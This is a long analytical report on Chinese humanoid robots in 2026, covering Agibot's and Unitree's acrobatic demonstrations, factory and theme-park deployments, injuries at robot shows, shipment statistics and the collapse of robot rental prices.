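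Agibot has since shown the A3 to live audiences, where editing can't improve the performance. It performed martial arts movements at a partner conference on 12 May, according to KrASIA's *Agibot debuts Expedition A3 robot in Hong Kong*. By early July it had also appeared on stage in Britain, at the launch event covered in Richards's *Chinese robotics company Agibot says humanoids could take over ‘dangerous’ jobs* (2026). The strongest evidence came in October, when 110 A3s jumped and flipped in Jinan during the record dance. That makes it hard to dismiss the February video as a lucky take, although its flying kicks may well be harder than the dance moves. Xinhua's *How a humanoid robot nails box jump* (2026) reported a clean jump onto a box in November, but did not give the height of the box.

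### The A3 Ultra

In July, Agibot launched the A3 Ultra, a version for longer shifts. According to Agibot (2026), it is 1.74 metres tall, weighs 60 kilograms and has 51 degrees of freedom, 20 more than the standard A3. The additional 20 are all in the hands, ten in each. The standard A3 comes with silicone hands that cannot grip, and it has neither depth cameras nor LiDAR, which measures distances with laser light. The Ultra has both kinds of sensor and can recharge itself.

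The additions mostly hinder acrobatics. The knees have the same peak torque of 320 newton-metres but must lift five more kilograms. The 378 joules that raise an A3 by 40 centimetres would raise an Ultra by only 34. The sensors help more on unfamiliar floors. Xinhua's *Humanoid robot navigates complex terrain on the fly* (2026) describes the Ultra climbing stairs and squeezing sideways through narrow gaps, adjusting its movements as it goes.

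At the launch, Peng Zhihui argued that the industry should stop judging robots by whether they can complete "an impressive demonstration once". The standard was reasonable, but Agibot's own video from five months earlier would not have met it. eWeek's *China's New Humanoid Robot Isn't Showing Off* (2026) described a general shift among Chinese manufacturers from stunts to working hours, but noted that the Ultra's endurance figures came from Agibot itself.

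### Unitree's acrobatics

The February announcement described a new era in which full-size humanoids had advanced from chatting and walking to martial arts. Unitree had arguably started that era nearly six weeks earlier, on 4 January, when it published a video of the H2, which is 180 centimetres tall and weighs 70 kilograms. Ngo (2026), in *China's Unitree six-foot humanoid robot shows off precise flying kicks*, describes flying kicks, backflips and a full-turn spinning kick that smashed a hanging watermelon. The H2 also kicked sandbags of 30 and 60 kilograms, which, unlike empty air, push back and can knock the robot off balance.

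Three days after the A3 video, Unitree's G1 and H2 robots performed kung fu at CCTV's gala. Unitree's *Kung Fu Meets Spring* (2026) lists consecutive single-leg flips, a backflip after two steps up a wall, and robots changing places at up to 4 metres per second. The robots also gripped martial arts props and switched between them. They combined LiDAR readings with measurements of their own movement to keep track of their positions after a flip. The programme was more varied and demanding than the one in Agibot's video. Xinhua described the gala as a live broadcast.

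Unitree reported a "launched aerial flip" with a maximum height of more than 3 metres, while Live Science's *Humanoid robots show off creepily impressive kung-fu moves during Lunar New Year* gave the height as nearly 3 metres. Unitree did not specify which part of the robot reached that height. The word "launched" suggests that a device helped throw the robot. A robot using only its legs would have to push with nearly eight times its own weight over a distance of 0.3 metres to then raise its centre of mass by 2 metres.

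Unitree's next jump did come from the robot's own legs. On 17 August it showed a prototype nicknamed "Superman", which it said could jump 2 metres from a standing start and run at 12.66 metres per second. Yicai's *Unitree's 'Superman' Robot Smashes Human Record for Standing Vertical Jump* quotes an industry insider who credited the motors' explosive power and the balancing software, and said the battery must not overheat.

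According to Humanoid.Guide (2026), the 2 metres refers to the height of the robot's feet, which passed the 200-centimetre mark on a measuring board. The closest human equivalent is therefore a standing jump onto a platform, for which the record is 1.70 metres. Jumpers can raise their feet further than the rest of the body by pulling up their legs. If the robot tucked its feet up by half a metre, its centre of mass rose about 1.5 metres, nearly four times as far as in the A3 example. For a 45-kilogram robot, that takes an average of 7.2 kilowatts over a push-off of 0.3 metres, or 4.8 kilowatts over 0.5 metres, compared with 1.8 kilowatts for the A3's jump.

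Superman's clip was also better evidence than most promotional footage. Humanoid.Guide noted that it was shot with a fixed camera, had a scale in the picture and was not cut during the jump. But TechNode pointed out that Unitree had not disclosed a test protocol covering repeatability.

| Robot | Height | Weight | Acrobatics shown in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agibot Expedition A3 | 173 cm | 55 kg | Flying kicks, "air walking", flips, box jump |
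| Unitree H2 | 180 cm | 70 kg | Flying and spinning kicks, backflips |
| Unitree G1 | 132 cm | 35 kg | Gala kung fu, together with the H2 |
| Unitree "Superman" | 170 cm | 45 kg | Standing jump of 2 m |

Superman has only 20 degrees of freedom and, according to Humanoid.Guide, practically no hands. It is a research machine for running and jumping, while the A3 carries two seven-jointed arms, a moving waist, a screen and loudspeakers because its customers want a performer. The A3 is therefore unlikely to jump as high. Within a week, a robot called Tien Kung Ultra beat Superman's figure with a standing high jump of 2.88 metres at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026).

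## Whether stage skill carries over to work and public places

Jumping records are good evidence of how well a robot's legs work, but they don't show how well it can use its hands. Agibot and Liu disagree about whether steadiness on stage prepares a robot to deal with customers. The answer depends on how much the robot's skill relies on knowing everything in advance. A dancing robot repeats a known movement on a known floor, but most manual work involves objects that vary in position, weight and stiffness. A robot that exactly repeats its last movement may miss the object or crush it.

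Work also leaves less room for error. The positioning system in Jinan could leave a dancer up to 10 centimetres off its mark without spoiling the dance. A gripper that opens 2 centimetres wider than a tablet computer has only 1 centimetre of clearance on each side.

Force is harder to plan than position. If two fingers press on an object from opposite sides, friction holds it up, and each finger must press with at least

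force = weight / (2 × friction coefficient)

A 500-gram tablet weighs 4.9 newtons. To hold it with a friction coefficient of 0.5, two fingers must each press with 4.9 newtons, or 9.8 if dust halves the coefficient. The tablet withstands either force, so an engineer can set a firm grip and ignore changes in friction. Fabric is harder to handle because it slips under a light grip and distorts under a slightly firmer one. "Handling fabric is like picking up tofu," said Lou Lingtong, general manager of the Chinese sewing-robot company Aitu, in Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026).

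### What carries over

A working robot needs much of what a dancing robot needs, but in different proportions.

| Skill or component | On stage | At work | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motors and joints | Short, fast movements | Long shifts, often under load | Mostly |
| Balance | The hardest part of a dance | Vital on legs, minor on wheels | Yes, for robots on legs |
| Batteries | An hour at most | Whole shifts, with swaps | Mostly |
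| Mass production | Identical robots for a formation | Spares and replacements at many sites | Yes |
| Fleet software | Timing and positions | Sharing out jobs that change during the day | Partly |
| Touch and grasping | Hardly needed | Most of manual work | No |
| Recovery from unforeseen errors | Catching a slip, hiding a gap | Finding a dropped part, clearing a jam | Hardly |

Agibot's dancing robots did best at balance, the skill that matters least on a flat factory floor. Sterling Anderson, General Motors' product chief, considers hands useful in factories but has said "it's not clear that legs are", according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026). Agibot's own factory model, the G2, uses wheels.

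Recovery also means different things on stage and in a factory. A dancing robot's control policy is trained to recover from shoves. A factory robot that drops a part has to notice the loss, find the part and check whether it is still usable, and dance training doesn't teach those skills.

### Tablets in Nanchang

The best-documented factory job of any Agibot robot is in Nanchang, in southeastern China, where Longcheer assembles phones and tablets for other brands. The first Agibot G2 robot arrived in December 2025, two months before the gala. By May 2026, eight G2s covered the whole tablet inspection section, according to Gasgoo's *AgiBot's 15,000th Embodied Robot Officially Rolls Off Production Line* (2026), which calls Longcheer "Hprose".

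*机器人工厂实地打工！智元精灵G2六天全透明直播产线作业成功率99.99%* (紫牛新闻, 2026) describes how a G2 takes a tablet off a conveyor, places it in a test cabinet and exchanges signals with the cabinet. After the test, the robot sorts the tablet as good or defective. The robots do this for tests of multimedia functions, sound, stray radio emissions and radio coupling.

In June, Agibot livestreamed the line for six days. The robots worked for 64 hours with a 99.99% success rate, and the line produced 17,625 tablets, according to *速度不及人工、成本高于机械臂，3C代工厂为何重押人形机器人？* (2026), an article from 第一财经, Yicai's Chinese-language service. These totals presumably came from the companies, but the article is the closest thing to an outside check because its reporter visited the plant.

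A success rate of 99.99% means about two failures in 17,625 operations. With 95% confidence, the true failure rate was below 0.04%. At the same confidence level, the gala's opening dance is consistent with a failure rate as high as nearly 12% for each robot. The six days in a factory are therefore much better evidence of reliability than the gala.

The rate does not cover everything that can go wrong. Some robots stopped during the livestream and soon restarted by themselves, and such pauses may not count as failures. In July, Agibot said the loss from downtime was under 4%, which could still be about two and a half hours out of 64.

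The robots are not faster than people. A G2 takes 18 to 22 seconds to serve two tablets, or 9 to 11 seconds each. Zhang Long, who leads the project at Longcheer, told 第一财经 that the customer's orders required one tablet every 11.25 seconds, so the robots are fast enough. A worker used to take 9 seconds while running seven test machines, while the robot the reporter watched was connected to four.

The line's total output of 17,625 tablets in 64 hours averages one every 13 seconds, slower than the 11.25 seconds the cycle times suggest. A delay at any station, including those where people work, could explain the difference.

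The eight robots replaced eight workers, whom Longcheer moved to other jobs. The batteries last about four hours, and staff still have to change them during the lunch break. 紫牛新闻 reported that the robots needed no continuous human intervention, which does not rule out occasional help. Ai Wen, an Agibot project director, said a G2 costs about as much as two years of a worker's labour. A robot that works both the day and night shifts could pay for itself sooner, if the plant has enough orders for both.

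Agibot says it integrated the robots into the line within 36 hours, while 第一财经 reports that the two teams spent nearly ten months reaching the present result. Both figures can be right if the 36 hours cover only the installation, but the longer one is more useful for a new customer's planning.

Longcheer already uses robot arms for inspection on its phone lines. They are cheaper and somewhat faster than the G2, and Zhang Long considers them the best choice for a single step. He wants humanoids because products now change about every six months, and adapting a line of arms is expensive. A G2 that could move to a new task with little reprogramming might be cheaper over several products. The Nanchang figures do not show whether it would be, since all eight robots do one kind of job on one line.

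Ai Wen said that robots can reach a 100% success rate on a single task but do much worse on long and complex ones, while electronics manufacturers require at least 99.5% overall. To meet that requirement in a ten-step job, a robot would need a 99.95% success rate on each step, because 0.9995¹⁰ ≈ 0.995. At 99% per step, which would be respectable in a laboratory, about one job in ten would fail.

Agibot's newer customers have chosen similar loading work. Robots joined a battery line at the carmaker SAIC-GM in March. In November, the first G2s started loading trays on a chip-testing floor in Shanghai, according to Gasgoo's *AgiBot Lands a Major Customer in Semiconductor Packaging* (2026). Gasgoo's *AgiBot Deploys Robots on Smartphone Production Lines* (2026) reports plans for dozens more at Lens Technology, a phone parts supplier.

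### Metal parts, fabric and parcels

In a trial at a large Chinese electronics manufacturer, a G2 completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error, or one every 12.6 seconds. Another G2 tapped holes in aluminium seat-belt parts in as little as 12.9 seconds, a job that had taken a worker about 18. Xinhua reported both results but attributed the second G2 to a company called PIABOT Robotics. It is probably the same model, since Agibot lists PIA Automation among its industrial partners. The seat-belt result is the clearest case of one of these robots outpacing a person, but it compares the robot's best time with a worker's usual time.

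Aitu's robots separate pieces of fabric successfully 97% of the time, for one product category and one type of fabric. Their failure rate is about 300 times that of the G2s with tablets. The comparison is imperfect because different companies built the robots and Aitu's are at an earlier stage, but the gap is about what one would expect if soft materials are much harder to handle than rigid ones. Aitu's robots are also slow. In 潮新闻's *人形机器人进厂，效率只有人工3成？* (2026), Zhang Hanwen, Aitu's chief executive, put their efficiency at 20 to 30% of a human worker's.

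Parcels are harder to handle than tablets because they vary in size and land on the belt at any angle, but easier than fabric because few are as limp. Robotera, a Beijing company, told Reuters that it had more than 100 parcel-sorting robots in 15 warehouses, or about seven per warehouse. Global Times repeated the claim in October. The robots turn each parcel so that its label faces up and put it in the right slot.

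In June, Liu Caiyi and Fu Junhua reported that humanoid robots were sorting more than 1,000 parcels an hour (*Humanoid robots sort over 1,000 parcels per hour*, 2026). The newest figures come from China Post's mail centre in Hangzhou, where 45 of Robotera's M7 robots feed small packages into the sorting system. They began testing in early September at 1,200 items an hour and have since passed 1,500, according to Gasgoo's *45 Robotera M7 Embodied Robots Start Work at China Post in Hangzhou* (2026).

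Gasgoo attributes the speed to "the system", which probably means one robot or one feeding station handling a package every 2.4 seconds. If the figure covered all 45 robots together, each would handle only one package every 108 seconds, which seems too slow to announce. Gasgoo gives no rate for dropped or misplaced packages, and frequent errors would make even a fast system much less useful.

| Task | Robot's speed | Worker's speed | Robot's success rate |
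|---|---|---|---|
| Loading tablets into test cabinets (G2) | 9–11 s each | 9 s | 99.99% |
| Tapping holes in seat-belt parts (G2) | 12.9 s at best | About 18 s | Not given |
| Loading fabric for sewing (Aitu) | 20–30% of a worker's | – | 97% for separating pieces |
| Feeding small packages (M7) | Over 1,500 an hour, probably per robot | Not given | Not given |

There are almost no independent measurements. Most of the numbers come from the manufacturers, who choose which trials to announce, so a customer's assessment is more valuable. BMW has tested humanoids from the American firm Figure in South Carolina, and Ulrich Wieland, its vice-president for logistics, said "they're still slower than humans." Carscoops also quotes Ben Armstrong of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who thinks simpler machines could do many of these robots' repetitive jobs for far less money.

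Boston Dynamics' Stretch, a single-armed robot on a wheeled base built for one job, supports Armstrong's point. Stretch robots have unloaded more than 50 million boxes and now handle about 800,000 a week, according to Robotics & Automation News' *Boston Dynamics says its Stretch robots have autonomously unloaded 50 million boxes* (2026). The weekly figure is roughly 45 times the six-day output of the Nanchang line. The fleets and tasks differ, so the ratio does not show which robot is better, but a warehouse robot clearly does not need a human shape or the ability to dance.

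### A long walk

In November 2025, three months before the gala, Agibot tested an A2 robot on a 106-kilometre walk from Suzhou to Shanghai's riverfront. The walk took three days, on roads with varying surfaces. According to heise's *Humanoid Robot Agibot A2 Walks Over 100 km in One Go*, the robot was a standard A2 Ultra, the same model customers receive. Agibot did not disclose how often its staff changed the batteries, which last three hours.

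If the robot walked for about 60 hours, it averaged 1.8 kilometres an hour, roughly a third of a person's usual pace, and needed around 20 sets of batteries. At half a metre per step, it took more than 210,000 steps. It could have stumbled at any of them, on a surface that Agibot had not prepared, and its motors were exposed to days of heat and wear. The walk is therefore stronger evidence of endurance than an hour of dancing shared among 200 robots, but the robot did not handle any objects.

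### Stations and a theme park

Guiding visitors is closer than factory work to what the robots did at the gala. Agibot is testing robots in Jinan metro stations, including Olympic Sports Center and Zhuanshan West Road, where they direct passengers, help manage crowds, patrol and greet visitors. Le Fil Robotique calls the trials pilots and expects figures on the robots' uptime to be an important next step. Until Agibot or the metro publishes such figures, the trials show only that a transport operator was willing to allow the robots in its stations.

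A rental company has also placed X2, A3 and G2 robots at Shanghai's Pudong Airport, where they answer questions and guide passengers, according to 浦东观察's *人形机器人加速“上岗”，浦东具身智能产业生态活力澎湃* (2026).

The fullest account of Agibot's robots in a public place is Ren Xiaoning's (2026) report on the Chimelong theme park in Zhuhai, *人形机器人的长隆首秀，它们被问倒，也学会了“放水”*, in the Economic Observer. Ren found more than 350 robots there in October and more than 100 people, mostly Agibot employees, looking after them. Agibot planned to start with one person for every three robots and wants to reach one for every 20, which would mean about 18 people for 350 robots.

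The planned performance went well. On opening day, more than 40 costumed robots finished an outdoor dance routine despite heat that had worried Xiong Yan, the Agibot executive in charge. Most problems came from visitors and long hours. Children queued to race a robot over an obstacle course until it could no longer keep up, and Agibot had to rotate three robots through the job. A guide robot stopped without warning. Another robot, which introduced the park's porpoises by name, got stuck when a child asked which were the younger brothers and sisters.

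One popular robot writes Chinese characters with a brush in a rehearsed movement, but a person does most of the handling. A staff member dips the brush in ink, puts it in the robot's hand, and bags the finished sheet for the visitor. Sometimes the arm stops halfway, and staff have to reset the program.

The robots also depend on conditions that a factory or theatre can provide more easily than a city can. They need cloud computers for some of their conversation, so the network operator reserved part of its 5G capacity for them. They work mainly indoors because rain can cause faults. These limits reflect the gap Liu described between the stage and open settings, although Agibot is trying to narrow it using the many mistakes its robots make in real use. Xiong said staff at Agibot's headquarters often fixed a reported problem the same day.

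### Accidents at robot shows

Performing robots brought closer to the public have already injured children. 第一财经's *机器人表演伤人，谁该为安全兜底？* (2026) describes two cases but does not identify the robots' makers.

In November 2025, a kindergarten group visited a science museum in Xiangyang, in central China. A staff member misjudged the safe distance during a demonstration, and a robot's kick hit a five-year-old girl on the upper lip. The museum and the company that ran the show sent people with her to medical appointments. They reached a settlement with her parents more than nine months later.

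The second accident happened in March 2026 at a shopping centre in Linyi, in eastern China. Four humanoids were performing on a stage behind a safety line, and staff had repeatedly told people to stay back. A boy climbed over the line, and a robot performing a martial arts routine struck him with its leg and injured him. An employee of the rental company said the robot could not quickly stop a movement once it had received the command.

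In June the press reported another case. Kowal (2026), in *Robot kopnął dziecko podczas pokazu*, described an accidental kick to a child during a martial arts show in China and said the incident ended well. According to Prada (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration*, engineers said the robot was functioning "as intended". That may well be accurate, and it is the central problem, because a policy that runs without camera images can complete its kick perfectly and still hurt a child it cannot detect.

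An emergency stop button is little help once a kick has begun, because a fast kick takes about 0.3 seconds and a person needs nearly that long to react. Keeping spectators at a distance works better. If the robot's leg reaches 0.8 metres and a child running at 2 metres per second covers another 2 metres before the robot stops, spectators need to start at least 2.8 metres away. This is close to the three metres that Brooks recommends for full-size walking robots. A robot that cannot interrupt its routine also needs a barrier that a child can't climb, since distance would only delay the collision.

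Zhou Di, an engineer on the science ministry's panel of experts, told Yicai (第一财经) that technical safeguards exist but many shows do not use them, because limiting force and range of movement makes a performance less impressive. He wants rigid barriers for routines with kicks or arm swings, mandatory limits on force, trained operators and stop buttons within reach. China does not require a licence to operate a performing robot. A former operator said a quick learner could master the controls in an hour or two.

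Liability usually falls on whoever runs the show. Luo Sikai, a lawyer, said the manufacturer does not have to pay without evidence that the robot was defective. This gives manufacturers less reason to build in protections that customers do not ask for. Insurers have started to cover injuries to third parties, but they have almost no record of past claims to base prices on. Nobody seems to know how many robot shows take place, so an accident rate cannot be calculated from the reported accidents.

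Beijing's Economic-Technological Development Area has begun a trial scheme to approve commercial robot performances. It requires a safety officer at the show and an electronic fence, which keeps the robot within a set area. The fence would protect people outside that area, but it would not by itself have stopped the boy in Linyi from climbing in.

Safety standards are also at an early stage. ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, relies on stopping the machine and, if necessary, cutting its power. That makes an arm bolted to the floor fairly safe, but a two-legged robot falls over when it loses power. In 2025 the international standards body ISO was drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that have to balance actively. It covers industrial workplaces, so it would not settle how far a robot performing kung fu should be from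 its audience. Xinhua lists the lack of common safety standards among the reasons humanoids are expensive to install in factories.

Agibot built safety features for Chimelong, where many visitors are children. Ren reports that the robots sense their surroundings in all directions and that a gesturing arm stops if someone suddenly comes within reach. The arms also yield when people pull them. These measures suit a guide that talks and points but are harder to apply to a jumping robot, which has to finish its movement to land safely.

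### Separate machines, partly separate methods

The factory results show that some of Agibot's robots can do useful work, but they only weakly support the company's interpretation of the gala. The first G2 reached Nanchang before the gala, and Longcheer's team then needed months of tests on tablets to make it reliable. The half-size X2, which did much of the dancing, isn't used in that work. Robotera and Boston Dynamics have also put robots without legs to work in warehouses. In July, Agibot itself said that its factory cases "differ from one-off motion demonstrations".

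Agibot also develops separate software for movement and for handling objects. In April, it listed its models for imitating and generating movement under "locomotion" and those for handling objects under "manipulation". 机器之心's *智元把"上班用"的机器人拉去比赛，拿了双榜第一* (2026) describes the manipulation group. GO works out what an instruction such as "tidy the room" requires. GE predicts the result of an action before the robot performs it, such as whether a bottle will stay upright. RW-RL is reinforcement learning on real robots, which practise until they can grasp an object reliably. The A3, by contrast, learned its tai chi and ballroom dancing mostly in simulation.

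Agibot's results at the World Humanoid Robot Games in August 2026 also support its view. It won 18 gold medals and did well at both kinds of task, with the A3 winning tai chi and the G2 winning events based on library and hotel work. The organizers set the tasks, so Agibot could not pick ones that suited its robots. In the library event, they didn't tell teams how the books would stand on the shelves, and the lighting differed from that in training. This made the event much closer to real work than a choreographed dance is.

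The rules gave autonomous work full weight and remote-controlled work half weight, according to 智东西's *金牌奖牌双第一！智元“机器人奥运”首秀杀疯了，最能打的是“打工人”* (2026). Agibot's robotic hands won seven of the eight dexterity events. In one, a hand had to find a spoon and a salt container and weigh out 20 grams of salt to within half a gram, which took 27 seconds. Only three of the seven wins were fully autonomous. The other four show that the hands are mechanically capable, but not how well software can control them. Medals also rank robots against each other on one day and do not measure how often a robot fails.

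The results suggest that one company can be good at both dancing and handling, but Agibot needs to show that dancing well makes a robot better at handling. If it did, the dancing robots would probably do the handling too. But at the games, as in Nanchang, Agibot gave most of that work to the G2.

The two kinds of robot do share a manufacturer. The G2 danced at the gala and also loads tablets in Nanchang, and Agibot's experience of building thousands of robots helps it deliver machines that don't break down. A gala is reasonable evidence of that reliability, which may be most of what a customer needs to know for jobs such as greeting visitors. A customer who needs robots to handle objects would learn more from spending an hour at the Nanchang line.

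The software for Agibot's stage robots and working robots may be converging. In September, the company announced AGILE 2.0, a model that combines vision, whole-body movement and object handling. 浦东观察 reported the announcement along with a company video of the A3 Ultra working in car showrooms, hotels and convenience stores, but gave no speeds or success rates. The Ultra has legs like the A3's and gripping hands, which the A3 lacks. If it handled goods in a shop nearly as reliably as the G2, Agibot would have much more direct evidence that its stage robots and working robots draw on the same skills.

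## Whether performing robots are a lasting business

Agibot can make money from a show even if its robots cannot handle goods. It can charge sponsors, license the programme to theatres, take it on tour, and sell or rent out the robots. It also gains if the publicity leads investors to pay more for its shares. By December 2026 the company was selling many more robots than a year earlier, and investors valued it at about four times as much. There was much less evidence that the gala itself had become a product.

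### Sponsors, licences and tours

Agibot disclosed no payments from the brands on stage, so sponsorship could have covered anywhere from none to a large part of the show's cost. Dao Insights named no sponsor either, and it gave no first venue for the planned tour.

The licensing plan was a little more definite, but the interested theatres and museums had expressed only what Xinhua called "cooperation intentions", which did not commit them to pay. Xinhua published its story the day after the show, before venues could learn much about the public's response. It is unclear whether any theatre or museum has since signed a contract or staged the gala, or whether a tour has begun.

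The nearest documented case is an exhibition at the Beijing Auto Museum, which ran from 4 July to 11 October. According to the Beijing government's listing, it had more than 20 interactive installations and three live robot performances, and Agibot and Unitree were among the companies taking part. So a museum was willing to put on robot performances, but as part of a display from several makers rather than as Agibot's own programme.

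Cost may be one obstacle, because a venue that buys the copyright still needs the robots. China Securities Journal's *“从每天一万三，降到每天三千九！”人形机器人行业迎来商业化大考* (2026) put the rent for Unitree's G1, with staff, at about 3,000 yuan a day in October, and its price in a Beijing shop at 85,000 yuan and up. Suppose that a theatre with 1,500 seats could get Agibot's robots on similar terms:

- Renting 200 robots would cost 600,000 yuan a day, or 400 yuan for every seat.
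- Buying 200 robots would cost 17 million yuan. Over 200 performances, that is 85,000 yuan a show, or 57 yuan a seat.
- Renting only 24 robots, enough for the opening formation, would cost 72,000 yuan a day, or 48 yuan a seat.

A permanent show could therefore afford the full cast, while a tour that stops for two nights would probably need a smaller one. The purchase costs don't include staff and repairs, which are considerable, judging by the large crew at the Chimelong theme park.

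Chimelong is the best evidence that a venue wants Agibot's robots for more than one evening. The robots perform there, but they also guide visitors, sell goods, greet hotel guests and help with science lessons. The research firm Counterpoint expects the number of Agibot robots in Chimelong's parks to approach 1,000 by the end of 2026, according to Infox.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). There were about 350 in October.

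### Selling robots

Robot sales bring in far more than a single show plausibly could. According to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026), Peng Zhihui said in October that Agibot's revenue was nearly 2 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, compared with 1.05 billion in all of 2025. The 2025 figure slightly exceeds the billion that Deng had thought possible.

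Agibot, citing Counterpoint, told Global Times that it shipped 9,700 humanoids in those six months. Dividing revenue by shipments gives about 206,000 yuan per robot, compared with 203,000 in 2025. Both figures overstate the average price because Agibot also sells components, training data and four-legged robots. But they are so close that the growth must have come mainly from selling more robots rather than raising prices.

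The gala may have won some of these customers, though production was already rising steeply before it. No published figure shows how many orders resulted from the show.

Whether Agibot shipped the most humanoids in 2025 depends on the source. According to TechNode's *China's AgiBot leads global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, Omdia says* (2026), Omdia put world shipments at about 13,000, with 5,168 from Agibot (39%), 4,200 from Unitree and 1,000 from UBTECH, a Shenzhen company. But Xinhua's *IPO, athletic feats and mass deployment show China's robot momentum* (2026) reported that Unitree had shipped over 5,500 humanoids that year, which would put it first. Xinhua had reported Omdia's ranking in February, so it has named both companies as the 2025 leader.

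Counts of the whole market for the first half of 2026 differ by thousands, but Agibot ranks first or has the largest share in all three counts that cover individual makers.

| Who counted | World shipments, January–June 2026 | Agibot | Unitree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | About 19,100 | 8,400 (44%) | 5,900 |
| Counterpoint | Over 22,000 | About 9,700 (over 43%) | Over 7,000 (31%) |
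| IDC | Nearly 25,000 | Over 8,600 (about 35%) | – |
| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance | Over 30,000 from Chinese makers alone | – | – |

The first set of figures is from GDN Online (2026), and the second is from Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026). IDC's count is from Gasgoo's *AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments With Over 8,600 Units in H1* (2026). The last count, by a Chinese industry alliance, is from ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026). The firms probably define "humanoid" differently, for instance in whether they include robots with wheels.

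By its own count, Agibot had built 15,000 robots by June. It shipped 5,168 in 2025, by Omdia's count. As a rough check, it could have shipped another 9,700 only if nearly every robot it built left the factory soon afterward.

Based on Counterpoint's figures, Agibot's third-quarter shipments were roughly level with its quarterly average in the first half, while the market grew by almost half. World shipments passed 16,000 in the third quarter, bringing the nine-month total above 38,000. Infox.ru reports that Agibot still led with 28.8%, ahead of Unitree with 26.1% and UBTECH with 19.8%. Agibot's share comes to about 4,600 robots, compared with an average of 4,850 a quarter in the first half.

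UBTECH accounted for much of that growth, rising from about 500 robots a quarter to nearly 3,200. Counterpoint credits a new series of lifelike robots designed to interact with visitors. UBTECH was not among the four humanoid makers at CCTV's 2026 gala, so a company can evidently grow quickly in this market without a televised New Year performance.

### Who buys them, and for what

Entertainment was the largest source of humanoid robot revenue in 2025, accounting for 26% of worldwide sales of more than 500 million dollars, according to Counterpoint Research's *Chinese Enterprises Leading Global Commercialization Wave of Humanoid Robots*. Data production and research came second, at 22%. Robots in this group record real-world movements for companies to train AI models on, or are used in laboratories.

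| Use | Share of revenue, 2025 | Share of shipments, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment, plus data production and research | 48% | Over 60% |
| Manufacturing | 17% | 13% |
| Services and guiding visitors | 15% | About 19% |
| Warehousing and logistics | 6% | 5% |

The two columns measure different things, so the table does not show that entertainment and research grew. Counterpoint says their combined share of shipments declined moderately in the first half of 2026. They probably make up a larger share of shipments than of revenue because many performing and laboratory robots are small, cheap models, such as Agibot's X2 and Unitree's G1.

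The two rivals depend on different parts of this market. Counterpoint Research says rental companies in China's entertainment business use the X2 widely, while the G1 gives Unitree its advantage in research and education. A university that buys a G1 to study walking can use it regardless of public interest in robot dances. Unitree may therefore have less to lose if the novelty fades, although universities have limited budgets too.

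Unitree is also profitable. Global Times reported a net profit of 387 million yuan for the first nine months of 2026, or 21% of revenue. Revenue, which includes sales of four-legged robots, rose 56% to 1.817 billion yuan. Agibot reported more revenue for six months than Unitree did for nine, but it gave no profit figure with it, and a company can grow quickly by selling at a loss.

In the third quarter, robots serving the public in parks, shops and similar places accounted for most of the market's growth, according to 东方财富网's *今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026), which cites Counterpoint. Use in factories and warehouses was still mainly trials. Counterpoint expects services and industry to overtake entertainment and research over the next five years.

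### Renting robots by the day

Most people who want a robot at a party need it for only a few hours, so they rent. In December 2025, two months before the gala, Agibot helped found Qingtian Rent (擎天租), an open rental platform, according to Caijing's *机器人“时薪”暴跌七成，租赁市场告别猎奇红利* (2026). By the time of the show, the platform was expanding across 50 cities with about 1,000 robots.

The platform raised its first outside money in January, and its orders in the first week of February were about 30% higher than in the week before, according to IT之家. That rise came before the gala on 8 February, so the New Year party season is a likelier explanation. On 13 November the platform announced another funding round, worth hundreds of millions of yuan, according to Gasgoo's *AGIBOT Completes New Funding Round Worth Billions of Yuan* (2026).

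Meanwhile, robot rental prices collapsed. After Unitree's robots danced at the state gala in January 2025, owners typically asked 8,000 to 15,000 yuan a day for a G1, and the highest quotes passed 20,000. China Securities Journal collected later prices from Qingtian Rent and two other rental businesses.

| Rental | Earlier price per day | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Qingtian Rent, company party, starting price | 13,300 yuan (December 2025) | 3,899 yuan |
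| Popular Unitree and Agibot humanoids | At least 8,000 yuan (June 2025) | About 3,500 yuan |
| Unitree G1 with staff | 6,000–8,000 yuan (second half of 2025) | About 3,000 yuan |
| Agibot Expedition A3 | 12,000–13,000 yuan (after its February debut) | 7,000–8,000 yuan |

Some advertised prices are much lower. IT之家 reported a Unitree humanoid starting at 289 yuan a day, but one dealer who advertised robots from 200 to 300 yuan admitted to Caijing that the price was meant to attract enquiries. A customer who rents a robot with an operator is more likely to pay a few thousand yuan.

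Caijing gives three reasons for the fall. Factories made many more robots, online platforms let customers compare prices, and humanoids were no longer rare at trade fairs. Qingtian Rent also pushed prices down by offering short rentals for 1 yuan in a ten-city promotion. Other rental firms that had bought Agibot's robots had to compete with this offer.

China had about 153,000 companies connected with robot rental in April 2026, according to Caijing, 56% more than a year before. Most cannot own a humanoid, because Omdia's total for 2025 and Counterpoint's for the first nine months of 2026 add up to only about 51,000 humanoids worldwide. The rest presumably rent out other machines, act as middlemen or merely list robot rental among their activities. Small firms that do own robots often rent out idle ones cheaply, which lowers prices for everyone.

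### When a rented robot pays for itself

The number of rental days an owner needs to recover the purchase price is

days = purchase price / (daily rent − daily costs)

Ai Lin, an e-commerce livestreamer in Hangzhou, paid 30,000 dollars for a first humanoid soon after the 2025 state gala and rents it out for 3,000 yuan a day, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese robots have captivated the world* (2026). At the article's exchange rate, the robot cost about 203,000 yuan. Ai's running costs are not public, so assume 1,000 yuan a day for an operator, transport and repairs:

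203,000 / (3,000 − 1,000) ≈ 102 days

Some owners could charge 10,000 yuan a day in early 2025, and at that rate the same robot would have paid for itself in 23 days. Early buyers did well, which helps explain why so many others followed.

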